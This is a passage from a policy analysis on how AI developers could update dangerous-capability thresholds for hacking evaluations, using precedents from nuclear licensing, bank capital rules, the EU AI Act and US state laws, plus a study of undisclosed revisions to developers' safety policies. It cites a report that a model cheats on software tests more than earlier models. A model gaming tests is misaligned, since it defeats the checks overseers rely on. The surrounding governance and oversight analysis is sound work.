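The developer might object that the anchors would also score higher with the new harness, so the threshold should rise too. If only the testers can use the improvement, the danger hasn't changed and the threshold should be converted to match the new measurement. But if attackers can use it, as customers could use the memory settings that raised GPT‑5.6 Sol's score, models have become more useful to attackers since the threshold was set, so it should not rise. The developer often won't know which is true, so the threshold should stay at 20% unless the approving body agrees to convert it.

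Later that year, a new trial suggests that amateurs need more capable models to succeed than people had thought. The approved calculation gives a threshold of 27%, which is below the upper bound of 30%. But the rule allows a rise of only five points, and this would be a rise of seven, so the developer needs fresh approval. Meanwhile, the threshold stays at 20%.

Both the size and the timing of the rise are reasons to look closely. With the threshold at 27%, the developer could release the model that scored 25% without safeguards. The new trial's result may be right, but the approving body should check who designed the trial and whether the participants had access to the improved harness. The rules should also limit total movement since the last approval, so that the developer can't raise the threshold in small steps, such as five points now and the other two next year.

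Finally, the new test becomes saturated, with the best models scoring between 97% and 99%, so the testers write a much harder third test. Anchors A, B and C fail every task in it. The leading models produce a good spread of scores on the third test, but they all score far above the 20% threshold on the second. No pair of anchors brackets the threshold and also gives useful scores on both tests, so the testers cannot interpolate.

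At this point the formula lapses and the threshold counts as crossed. The developer must add safeguards to every new model until the approving body accepts a value on the third test. Small models that score well below 20% on the second test could be exempt, because that test can still measure them.

Without this provision, the developer would benefit when its test stopped working, since it could claim that no valid threshold applied. The Basel rules also avoid rewarding a missing or failed measurement. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch from the bank's own model to a standard formula set by regulators. The AI version is stricter in one respect, because every strong new model will need safeguards, even if it is harmless. This gives the developer good reason to help produce a new test early.

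### When the developer must recalculate

In the example, events triggered each calculation. The approving body could instead schedule the calculations for fixed dates, such as the first day of every quarter. Fixed dates are easy to check, and a developer that expects an unwelcome result can't postpone them. But if a better trial appears just after one of these dates, the threshold may be wrong for almost three months.

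AISI's figures show how hard it is to choose the right interval. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year, and two later models exceeded even that trend. A timetable that looked cautious in November could have seemed slow by spring. The figures measure model capabilities rather than thresholds, but tests become outdated sooner when models improve faster.

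Events respond to change more quickly, but the approving body must define them carefully. The release of a new model seems an obvious choice. Yet the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview had the same name, and AISI noted that substantial gains can come from a later version of a model without a new release. A trigger based on releases could have missed the change. Suitable events would include:

- a new version of the test, or a correction to its scoring
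- a completed trial with people
- a change of harness, tools or number of attempts that raises any tested model's score by more than a set amount
- a new version of a model that has had substantial further training

The developer may be the only one who knows that some of these events have happened, and it may prefer to ignore them. The approving body can reduce this problem by also requiring the developer to rerun the approved tests on set dates, perhaps every six months, whether or not any of these events has happened. If the developer misses a date, it could lose the right to loosen the threshold until it has run the tests, so missing results would count against it much as missing data counts against a bank.

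The trigger for replacing a test should come well before saturation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed for 16 hours or more, which makes measurements in that range unstable. In AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the small token limit. If testers wait until a test is saturated, they may have no anchors left near the threshold. In the invented example, the rule could require work on a third test to begin when any model reaches 60% on the second, while there are still models with middling scores to connect the two tests.

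### How much easier tightening should be

If the approving body wants stronger evidence for loosening a threshold than for tightening it, the formula can use the trial's estimate for tightening and the stricter end of the estimate's interval for loosening. Suppose the threshold is 20% and a new trial gives an estimate of 24%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 27%. The threshold rises only to 21%. If the developer wants more of the increase, it can pay for a larger trial to narrow the interval. If the estimate is 17% instead, the threshold falls to 17% at once.

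This difference does more harm over time. Suppose the danger does not change, so the right threshold stays at 20%, and the developer runs a trial every year with a random error of five percentage points either way at 95% confidence. If the rule accepts every lower result and never allows a rise, the threshold after five trials will be about three points too low on average, because the rule keeps the lowest of five noisy results. The developer will have restricted harmless models, including some that people need to defend their own systems.

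The approving body could instead tell the developer to combine all valid trials in each calculation. Combining five trials of the same size would reduce the margin of error from five points to about 2.2. The combined figure would respond more slowly to a real change, so a sharply lower result should still take effect immediately while the approving body decides whether to combine it with the others. The lower bound of 15% also limits how far a series of unlucky trials can push the threshold down.

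An AI rule could copy the Basel multiplier's asymmetry. A bank with no exceptions has the same multiplier, 1.50, as a bank with four, so an unusually good year doesn't lower it. But old exceptions drop out of the count after 250 trading days, and a bank whose model performs well again returns to 1.50 without a special decision. Similarly, if one trial lowers an AI threshold from 20% to 17% and later trials support 20%, the developer could return to 20% under the formula, because the approving body has already accepted that value. The developer would need the stronger evidence only to go above 20%.

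## Finding legal authority for the rule

The NRC, the FDA and bank regulators can approve an update method because companies already need their permission by law. An operator can't run a reactor without a license, so the NRC can decide which numbers the operator may change without further approval. A body that wants to approve a method for updating AI thresholds needs similar authority, and in most places no law provides it.

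### What governments approve now

Neither the European Union nor any US state requires a developer to get a license before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). China comes closer to requiring one. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, officials test a model before its release. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. This threshold is tied to official permission, but it mainly concerns prohibited content, and there is no formula for updating it.

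There is no public example of a regulator approving a standing update rule for a frontier model's evaluation thresholds. Until a law provides for one, the rule has to rest on a contract, an industry code or a voluntary commitment.

A contract is the quickest form of legal authority to arrange. A government agency that buys or tests a model could agree with the developer on the approved method and the bounds, and keep the right to end the agreement. But the contract binds only those who sign it, and outsiders usually can't enforce it. An agency that wants to use the model also has a reason to accept a loose threshold, so it would be a poor approving body.

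### Changes planned in advance under the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act already lets companies plan some changes in advance, but it applies to systems classified as high-risk because of their use, not to frontier models as such. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later substantial modification requires a new assessment.

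Some systems continue to learn after their sale. Under Article 43(4), a change in such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and learns from employers' choices. The company could write a plan that states how far the software may change the weight it gives to work experience, and how the company will check that the rankings remain accurate and fair. The software could then learn within those limits without a new assessment. The plan wouldn't cover a new purpose, such as deciding whom to dismiss, if the company started selling the software for that.

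This resembles an FDA change plan and is limited as a precedent for the same reason, which is that the product changes but the requirements don't. Article 43(4) also provides less outside scrutiny than the FDA does. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so the company that plans the changes may be the only one to judge the plan. There is also no practical experience yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

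### The EU code for frontier models

Frontier models come under a different part of the AI Act, and developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories write a safety and security framework that includes the risk levels at which they will act. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any updated framework within five business days of confirming the update, with a log of what changed and why.

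The AI Office doesn't have to approve the update before it takes effect. The NRC doesn't approve each reactor's Core Operating Limits Report either, but it has already approved the method used to calculate the limits. The code doesn't require prior approval of the method, so a signatory can send the AI Office a new threshold and a new method for calculating it on the same day.

The AI Office could partly fill this gap without new legislation by stating publicly that it considers a particular method adequate. A developer that followed the method could then reasonably expect no enforcement action for doing so. But the statement would be guidance rather than formal approval, and a court could disagree with it.

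The code is more useful for dividing up the work inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Signatories must describe these assignments in their frameworks and provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work. A developer with a standing update rule could have risk owners calculate a new threshold and the assurance team repeat the calculation, so that nobody whose model is waiting for release would have the final word on loosening its threshold.

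### State laws in the United States

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities and any criteria that trigger an update to the framework. A developer could therefore put a complete standing update rule in its framework now, including the formula, the bounds and the events that require a new calculation.

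The state would then have some power to enforce the rule. If the published formula subtracts a margin of four tasks and the developer subtracts two, the attorney general could seek a penalty for violating the framework. But the developer could avoid the penalty by changing the formula first. When a developer materially modifies its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could loosen a threshold on March 1, release a model on March 2 and explain its reasons on March 31.

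SB 53 also leaves unclear whether a new threshold calculated under an unchanged formula is a material modification. A developer could argue that it has only applied its framework. To prevent this argument, the framework should commit the developer to publishing every new value.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends SB 53's general approach. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. This also produces information that lawmakers can use later. For a standing update rule, though, the timing of the check matters, because a developer could use a method to loosen a threshold and may release the model before the state has checked that method.

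California is more cautious about updating its own legal definitions. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. Only the legislature can make the changes, so this is discretionary adaptation with a scheduled review, and its speed depends on how quickly the legislature acts.

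Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced that prohibition with duties closer to California's and put an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The original wording would have given a court or regulator a reason to ask whether a threshold was safe. Under the amended law, they would mainly ask whether the developer has published a framework and followed it.

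Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor could recalculate a threshold and report whether the developer had followed its published method, which would make a voluntary rule more credible. But this check wouldn't establish whether the method is good enough, which an approving body must also judge.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, came closer to creating an approving body. In its original form, the bill would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. Each organization would have needed a plan for keeping risks acceptable, and the attorney general could have revoked its designation if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. Such an organization could approve standing update rules, because a developer could lose that protection if the organization withdrew its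 approval. A related bill, AB 1405, dealt with who could work as an AI auditor and how auditors should stay independent.

### How far lawmakers can delegate a moving number

A legislature that wants to authorize standing update rules must determine how much it may delegate. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law, but Congress may let an agency fill in the details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court introduced that phrase in 1928 in a case about tariff rates that the President could adjust using a method set by statute.

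The Tariff Act of 1922 set import duties and required the president to adjust them when they didn't match the difference between American and foreign production costs. He could raise or lower a duty by up to 50%. After an investigation by the Tariff Commission, President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, a chemical, from four cents a pound to six, the most the law allowed. An importer, J. W. Hampton, argued that only Congress could set a tax, and lost. Congress had fixed the goal, the method and the bounds, and the president had applied them. A standing update rule for an AI threshold also has a goal, a method and bounds that are fixed in advance and applied later.

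A more recent case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, which American telecommunications companies must pay into. Each quarter, a private nonprofit forecasts the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecast to set the percentage of revenue that companies must pay. If the FCC takes no action within 14 days of announcing the proposed figure, the figure counts as approved. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this system by six votes to three. The majority found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the nonprofit only advised the agency, which kept the power to decide.

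This decision supports the 30-day wait suggested earlier for loosening an AI threshold, since silence from the regulator can count as consent if the regulator is free to object. It also suggests a limit, because the nonprofit forecasts costs, which accountants can compare with actual spending, while an AI threshold depends partly on how much danger people should accept. Congress or an agency should make that judgment. Three justices thought that even the telephone fund went too far, so a statute that left the safety goal vague would be legally risky.

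Courts are more suspicious when private companies get power over their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. A developer that updates its own threshold binds only itself, but if its trial changed the threshold for every other company, the approving body would need to review the result and adopt it as its own decision.

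Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows lawmakers to delegate to the Commission the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law through acts that apply generally. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Lawmakers can keep the right to revoke the power or to object to an individual act. Under the AI Act, the Commission's delegated powers, including its power over the compute threshold, run for five years from August 2024. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to each act and can extend this by another three.

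Under Article 290, if the EU wanted a formula to update a threshold that applies to all developers, the law itself would have to contain the formula, or the Commission would have to adopt each new value. The Commission couldn't let a developer set the values. But approving a method for one developer is an individual decision, much like approving one company's change plan. So lawmakers could give the Commission that job outside Article 290, provided they set the safety goal and limits themselves.

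The Court of Justice has also restricted which powers EU institutions may delegate to outside bodies. In *Meroni* (1958), it allowed them to delegate clearly defined executive powers that they could supervise, but not wide discretion over policy. It would therefore be legally safer to have an outside evaluator check anchor models and repeat calculations than to let it decide how much help with hacking is acceptable.

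### Tests that change after a law names them

A law can also adopt a privately written standard by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. US federal agencies can incorporate only a particular edition, so if the private organization revises the standard, the legal duty stays the same until the agency adopts the revision.

The NRC's rules on testing reactor steel refer to a standard from the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a private organization. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (1995), the rules named the 1973, 1979 and 1982 editions. Operators could use a later edition than the one that applied when they ordered their reactor vessel, but none after 1982, so ASTM could keep revising its standard without changing any operator's duties.

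Laws that cite AI tests have reason to name an edition, because a revision can change a model's score. GPT-5's time horizon went from 138 minutes to 214 when METR changed its tasks and software. Suppose a law had required safeguards for models above 180 minutes on METR's "current" tests. METR's revision would have triggered the duty for GPT-5, although the model was the same and METR had no authority to regulate anyone. If the law had named the old edition, the duty would have depended on tests that METR no longer used.

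A standing update rule can avoid both results. The authorizing text names the edition of the test and the method for converting the threshold to the next edition. A new edition has no legal effect until someone runs the anchor models on it and the result passes the approved checks. The legislature or agency thus consents to a known procedure rather than to whatever a private organization may publish later.

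People also need to be able to read the rules that bind companies. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU had to give the public access to certain product-safety standards that had become part of EU law, even though private bodies had written them and sold copies. A body that approves a method for updating AI safety thresholds should expect the public to demand access to it too. The body can keep hazardous test questions secret, but will find it much harder to justify keeping the update formula secret.

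### The Perry reactor and the right to a hearing

Moving a number out of a license can also take away the public's chance to object when the number changes. A dispute over this issue involving the Perry nuclear plant in Ohio began soon after the NRC started moving other limits into separate reports.

Neutrons gradually make the steel of a reactor vessel brittle. To track the damage, operators place capsules of sample steel inside the vessel and remove them for testing on a schedule. Perry's license included that schedule, so changing it required a license amendment, with public notice and the opportunity for a hearing. In January 1991 the NRC invited operators to move the schedule into the plant's safety analysis report, which each operator keeps up to date. NRC regulations already required the agency to approve schedule changes, so it thought the license requirement was duplicative.

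Perry's operator asked for the change, and the NRC granted it. A citizens' group, Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, and one of its members, Susan Hiatt, challenged the amendment. They accepted that the license didn't have to contain the schedule, but objected that the NRC would still review every change, so the amendment excluded only the public from the process. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests a license amendment may affect can request a hearing. They argued that a schedule change important enough to need the NRC's approval was in effect a license amendment.

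The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, the panel of judges that hears such disputes within the NRC, ruled in 1992 that the group had no standing to bring the case. The Commission, the agency's governing body, reversed that decision in 1993. The parties then disagreed about one sentence in the regulations, which said that a proposed schedule "must be approved prior to implementation". NRC staff argued that this was ambiguous and that a change needed approval only if it departed from the ASTM standard. The Board found the sentence clear and ruled for the group on October 4, 1995.

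In its *Petition for Review*, the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company asked the Commission to overturn the ruling, which would have required notice and an opportunity for a hearing for every future schedule change. The outcome also affected the many other plants that had already moved their schedules. In 1996 the Commission reversed the Board. According to Cordes's (1997) *Annual Report on Commission Adjudication*, the Commission agreed with the group that the NRC had to approve every schedule change in advance, but concluded that such an approval was not a license amendment, so the public had no right to a hearing.

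The NRC has since described the test as whether an approval gives the operator greater operating authority or otherwise alters the original terms of the license. When NRC staff check a new schedule against a technical standard that already applies, they are enforcing the license rather than changing it.

This test would give different answers for different changes to an AI threshold. Tightening the threshold never gives the developer more authority. Loosening it is harder to classify, because the developer may then release a model that it previously had to hold back or protect. If the original permission required the developer to follow "the current value calculated by the approved method", the developer arguably already had authority to use a looser value within the bounds. If the permission specified a threshold of 20 tasks, changing it to 23 would alter the permission's terms. A court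 could therefore reach opposite results in two cases with the same facts because the permissions were worded differently.

In Perry, the Commission accepted less public participation, but the operator still needed the NRC's approval for each new schedule. A standing update rule would remove both the public hearing and the regulator's technical review of each change, so the decision supports such rules less strongly than it first appears.

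### What the public loses

A later California case, the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), shows how much a hearing can matter. Pacific Gas & Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, was supposed to remove a steel sample called Capsule B and test it for evidence about the reactor vessel's condition in later years. The NRC let the company postpone the test in 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2023. When two environmental groups asked for a hearing on the latest delay, the agency refused.

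The federal appeals court upheld the refusal, relying partly on the Perry decision. The reactor's original testing program followed ASTM's 1970 edition, which required operators to remove only three capsules. Capsule B was an extra, meant to supply data for a license renewal. The license set no deadline for removing it, so postponing the removal didn't amend the license.

The judges said they shared the groups' concerns about public safety. They noted that the company had not removed and tested a capsule from this reactor for about two decades, and the last credible data was even older. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but it shows that a court can find a series of delays worrying and still have no legal basis for stopping them.

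The groups also went to court too late to challenge the earlier postponements. Anyone who objects to an NRC order has 60 days to go to court, and the judges treated each postponement as a separate decision with its own deadline. The agency had not announced the postponements in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but the court considered posting them in the agency's searchable online database sufficient notice.

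These rules would make it hard to challenge an AI threshold that a developer loosens gradually. Suppose the developer raises the threshold from 17 tasks to 21, one task at a time, and an outside researcher notices only after the last change. The researcher could challenge at most the step from 20 to 21, which looks harmless on its own. Under a standing update rule, there might be no official decision to challenge, because the developer made each change and the approving body only received a notice.

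Some of this loss may be worth accepting, because a hearing on every change would defeat the purpose of the rule. The Perry dispute took more than five years from the operator's 1991 request to the Commission's final ruling, and it was about procedure, not whether any particular schedule was safe. Developers would release and replace many frontier models in that time. An objection can also do more good while the approving body is choosing the method, because if it succeeds, it corrects every later value.

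But people can't foresee every problem with a method, and some will become visible only after several updates. The Diablo Canyon groups could hardly have objected in 2006 to four postponements made between 2008 and 2023. A one-time hearing on the method is therefore fair for routine conversions between tests, but outsiders need a way to reopen the question when updates repeatedly increase the amount of danger that developers may accept without safeguards.

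### Clauses for an authorizing text

A statute, regulation, code or contract could authorize a standing update rule. Whichever is used, its text needs to cover five subjects. The examples below use the invented hacking threshold, for which the approving body last accepted a value of 20 tasks.

| Clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The developer may change only the number of tasks at which it must add safeguards. It may not change the safety goal, the duty, the criterion or the approved method. |
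| Bounds | The value must stay between 14 and 24. The developer may raise it by no more than two tasks in any 12 months. |
| Notice | The developer must publish the old value, the new value and the calculation on the day it adopts a change. A higher value takes effect 30 days later. |
| Power to suspend | The approving body may suspend the rule immediately and must publish its reasons. During a suspension, the developer must use the current value or 20, whichever is lower. |
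| Public comment | Before approving, changing or renewing the method, the approving body must publish it, accept comments for 60 days and answer the main objections in writing. |

The scope clause should state that a value within the bounds applies the original permission and doesn't amend it. Otherwise, a developer or its critics may have to ask a court to settle the question that divided the NRC and its own licensing board at Perry. The clause should also state that anything outside the bounds does amend the permission, so that the developer can't present a new kind of test as a routine update.

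Notice has to reach people who might object. In the Diablo Canyon case, the court accepted a public database as sufficient notice, but it did little to help the groups involved. An approving body could send each notice to anyone who subscribes, and show the total change since its last approval alongside the latest change. If the law sets a deadline for challenges, it should still let people contest the combined effect of several increases after the time for challenging the early ones has passed.

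New evidence that the method is unreliable should be enough to justify a suspension, without proof that the developer broke the rule. SB 53's penalties deal with violations, but a developer can follow a faulty formula exactly and still get a dangerous threshold. Outsiders should be able to submit such evidence and request a suspension, and the approving body should have to answer within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. Its answer would be an official decision that a court could review. In a contract, the parties would have to grant outsiders this right explicitly.

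Commenters on the method need enough information to find its mistakes. The approving body should publish the formula, the results of past trials, the error rates from validation and several worked examples, including at least one in which the method loosens the threshold. If evaluators with security clearance must check hazardous questions in private, the body should publish their conclusions, including any disagreements, before the comment period begins.

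## Recording each update and catching gradual loosening

A limit on total movement works only if somebody counts the movement correctly. Suppose testers repair the invented hacking test twice a year. Each repair requires a conversion, which rarely gives a whole number of tasks, so the developer rounds up. Rounding up adds half a task on average, so after six conversions in three years the threshold is about three tasks too high. That cancels the reduction from 20 tasks to 17 that followed the second trial. A limit on yearly increases won't catch this if conversions don't count toward it.

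An approving body can prescribe the rounding, but the developer will still make many other small decisions, such as whether to exclude a participant who left a trial early or repeat a run that crashed. A higher threshold saves the developer time and money, while most of the added risk falls on other people. The threshold can become too loose without anyone cheating. Suppose staff analyze a trial in two reasonable ways and use the higher answer. If the answers have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one task, the chosen value will be about 0.56 tasks too high on average. Each decision is easy to defend, and an outsider who compares each new value only with the previous one sees only small changes.

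### What developers disclose about their own revisions

AI developers have revised their safety policies many times, and those revisions show how much a reader can learn from a developer's own account of a change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' policies and the accompanying changelogs and announcements. Seven of the twelve had published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

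A commitment here is any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". A change is material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The change was announced if they would, partially announced if the account mentioned the right area but left out the direction or substance, and silent if the account didn't identify the change at all. For example, Microsoft partially announced that it would discuss improvements to its policy at least every twelve months instead of every six, because its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence".

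The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Four of the 12 pairs came from xAI, which published no account of any revision, so the rates cover the other eight.

| Type of change | Number | Silent, strict reading | Silent, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 70% | 33% |
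| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| New commitment | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All material changes | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The 95% confidence interval is 59% to 69% for the strict rate and 26% to 35% for the lenient rate. Across all 12 pairs, including xAI's, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of these weakened or removed a commitment or moved it elsewhere. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

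The table also shows that the difference between weakenings and strengthenings depends on the strict reading and almost disappears on the lenient one. Developers mentioned the general area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to explain how the weakened commitment had changed. Zhu considers two explanations from research on organizations. One is that people who write changelogs describe the changes they set out to make and overlook the rest. That would leave gaps, but it wouldn't make weakenings harder to see than strengthenings. The other is that organizations describe what they add and say less about what they loosen, which fits the strict figures better. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

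Some changes affected thresholds directly. Google DeepMind had defined one level of AI research ability by progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number, though the company described its definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement. xAI had required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. In June 2026 it replaced that figure with a general description of acceptable risk and published no explanation. A list of old and new values would have missed DeepMind's change, because the surrounding wording changed and no new number replaced the old one.

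Longer accounts did little to help. The strict rate had a rank correlation of −0.24 with an account's length and −0.58 with the number of separate items it listed, though eight pairs are too few to establish either relationship. Redlines, which mark every edit to the text, gave the best results. Zhu traced one revision that Anthropic had redlined and found five material changes, all marked. The two written summaries that Anthropic published with it omitted two of the five on the strict reading.

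These figures have substantial limits. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass, three re-runs and the later checks, and Zhu settled the disagreements, having written the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the result. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 and often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that is a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate is more dependable than the lenient one, because it moved only from 67% to 64% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

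The rates also depend on the unit counted. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments gives 49% on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one. Nobody has measured other regulated industries the same way, so it isn't clear whether 64% is unusually high.

California's SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, and the EU code calls for a changelog, but Zhu found no sign that silence about changes has become less common. The strict rate of silence was 60% for revisions published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% afterward, though there were too few revisions in either period to show much about the law's effect. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. A standing update rule could include that requirement from the start.

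### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. In the previous version, Anthropic promised to compare each model in training with the models that required stronger security, and to pause training if the new model was at least as capable and the security wasn't ready. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

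Anthropic announced this change and defended it at length. It wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable" for one company acting alone, and it rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels. The new version separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. This approach is reasonable because a promise that a company expects to break gives the public little protection, and a pause by one careful developer may let a less careful one take the lead.

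The main objection is that a safety duty should not depend on competitors. Before version 3.0 appeared, Stelling and colleagues found several policies that measured risk relative to other developers, and they warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry. If three developers are close to one another, none has a significant lead, and a condition like Anthropic's would excuse all three.

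A second criticism is that Anthropic left some changes out of its explanation. Of the revision's 86 material changes, Zhu classified 56 as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment, four as strengthening one and 26 as additions. Anthropic left 58 of the 86 unexplained on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient reading. In an explanation of more than 14,000 words, it didn't mention that it had dropped its commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

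One partly announced change concerned the kind of trigger a standing update rule would need. Anthropic had promised a full assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in elicitation. Version 3.0 introduced risk reports every three to six months. In its announcement, Anthropic gave the new timetable but didn't say that it had removed the fourfold trigger.

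Anthropic is also the only one of the twelve developers that publishes redlines. It published them for five of its eight revisions, including every one after version 3.0, but not for version 3.0 itself, the largest revision. An approving body should therefore require a redline for every revision.

### Screening changes before they take effect

Someone has to decide whether a proposed change falls within the standing update rule. Reactor operators face this decision whenever they replace equipment or rewrite a procedure. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the text of section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations as of July 9, 2026. An operator may make a change without a license amendment only if the technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. In simplified form, the operator asks whether the change would:

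1. more than minimally increase how often an accident already analyzed would happen
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction
5. make a new type of accident possible
6. make possible a malfunction with a result nobody has analyzed
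7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
8. depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis

If the answer to any question is yes, the operator needs approval before making the change. The fifth and eighth questions are the most useful for AI thresholds. An approving body could adapt them to ask whether a change would let through a kind of attack that the trials didn't cover, or whether it alters the approved method.

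The eighth question also fills a gap in the reactor precedent. In June 1999 the NRC had no general test for which changes to a method needed review, but the version of section 50.59 it published that October supplied one. An operator may change part of a method if the results are essentially the same or more cautious, and may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended use. An AI developer that rewrote a test's prompts could apply the first part by running the anchor models with both sets of prompts. It would need approval only if their scores fell, because the threshold would then be harder to reach.

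A nuclear plant operator must record why each change didn't need a license amendment, keep records of changes to the plant until its license ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. That interval is far too long for AI, because a developer could loosen a threshold, release several models and replace them all before the first report.

Another weakness of Section 50.59 as a model is that its screening questions, though good at catching an unusual change, can let a series of ordinary ones through. When an operator assesses a new change, its baseline safety analysis already includes the changes it has made since the last update. If each change raises the frequency of an accident by 2%, and everyone accepts that as minimal, ten changes raise it by 22% without any of them needing approval.

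NRC (2026) announced a proposal on July 1 to rewrite much of its licensing system, including this section. Under the proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. They could also change methods that now need NRC review if they adopt an acceptable program for checking models and measuring their uncertainty. The NRC would then review that program instead of each new model. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the Commission hopes to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

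This proposal is a poor precedent for AI so far, because the NRC can judge a validation program against reactor measurements and AI evaluation has nothing comparable. An approving body for AI should keep the existing rule and itself review changes of method.

European bank regulators sort changes to banks' credit-risk models by size. A bank with permission to use its own model applies it to its loans to calculate its risk-weighted exposures, the total on which its capital requirement is based, so a lower total means the bank needs less capital. Commission Delegated Regulation 529/2014 divided model changes into three tiers, using both percentages and lists of important kinds of change. The table gives the percentages the Commission adopted in 2014, with a possible equivalent for an AI threshold. The European Banking Authority began revising the criteria in 2024.

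| Tier | Credit-risk model | AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the change | A fall of at least 15% in risk-weighted exposures for the loans the model covers, or at least 1.5% for the whole bank | A new method, a value outside the bounds, or loosening beyond the permitted total |
| Notice before the change | A fall of at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Any other loosening |
| Notice after the change | Other changes | Tightening, and corrections that affect no model's score |

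The percentages apply only to falls, so a change that makes the bank hold more capital doesn't need approval on account of its size. An approving body would want the same preference for tightening. Under the regulation, banks must also not split one important change into several smaller ones, and must choose the stricter tier when in doubt. An AI developer should have to follow both rules. But suppose a model accounts for a tenth of a bank's risk-weighted exposures, and the bank makes several unrelated changes that each cut the model's share by 4%. Each change lowers the whole bank's total by only about 0.4%, which is too little to reach even the second tier on size alone, so a tier system also needs a running total.

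### Adding up changes in both directions

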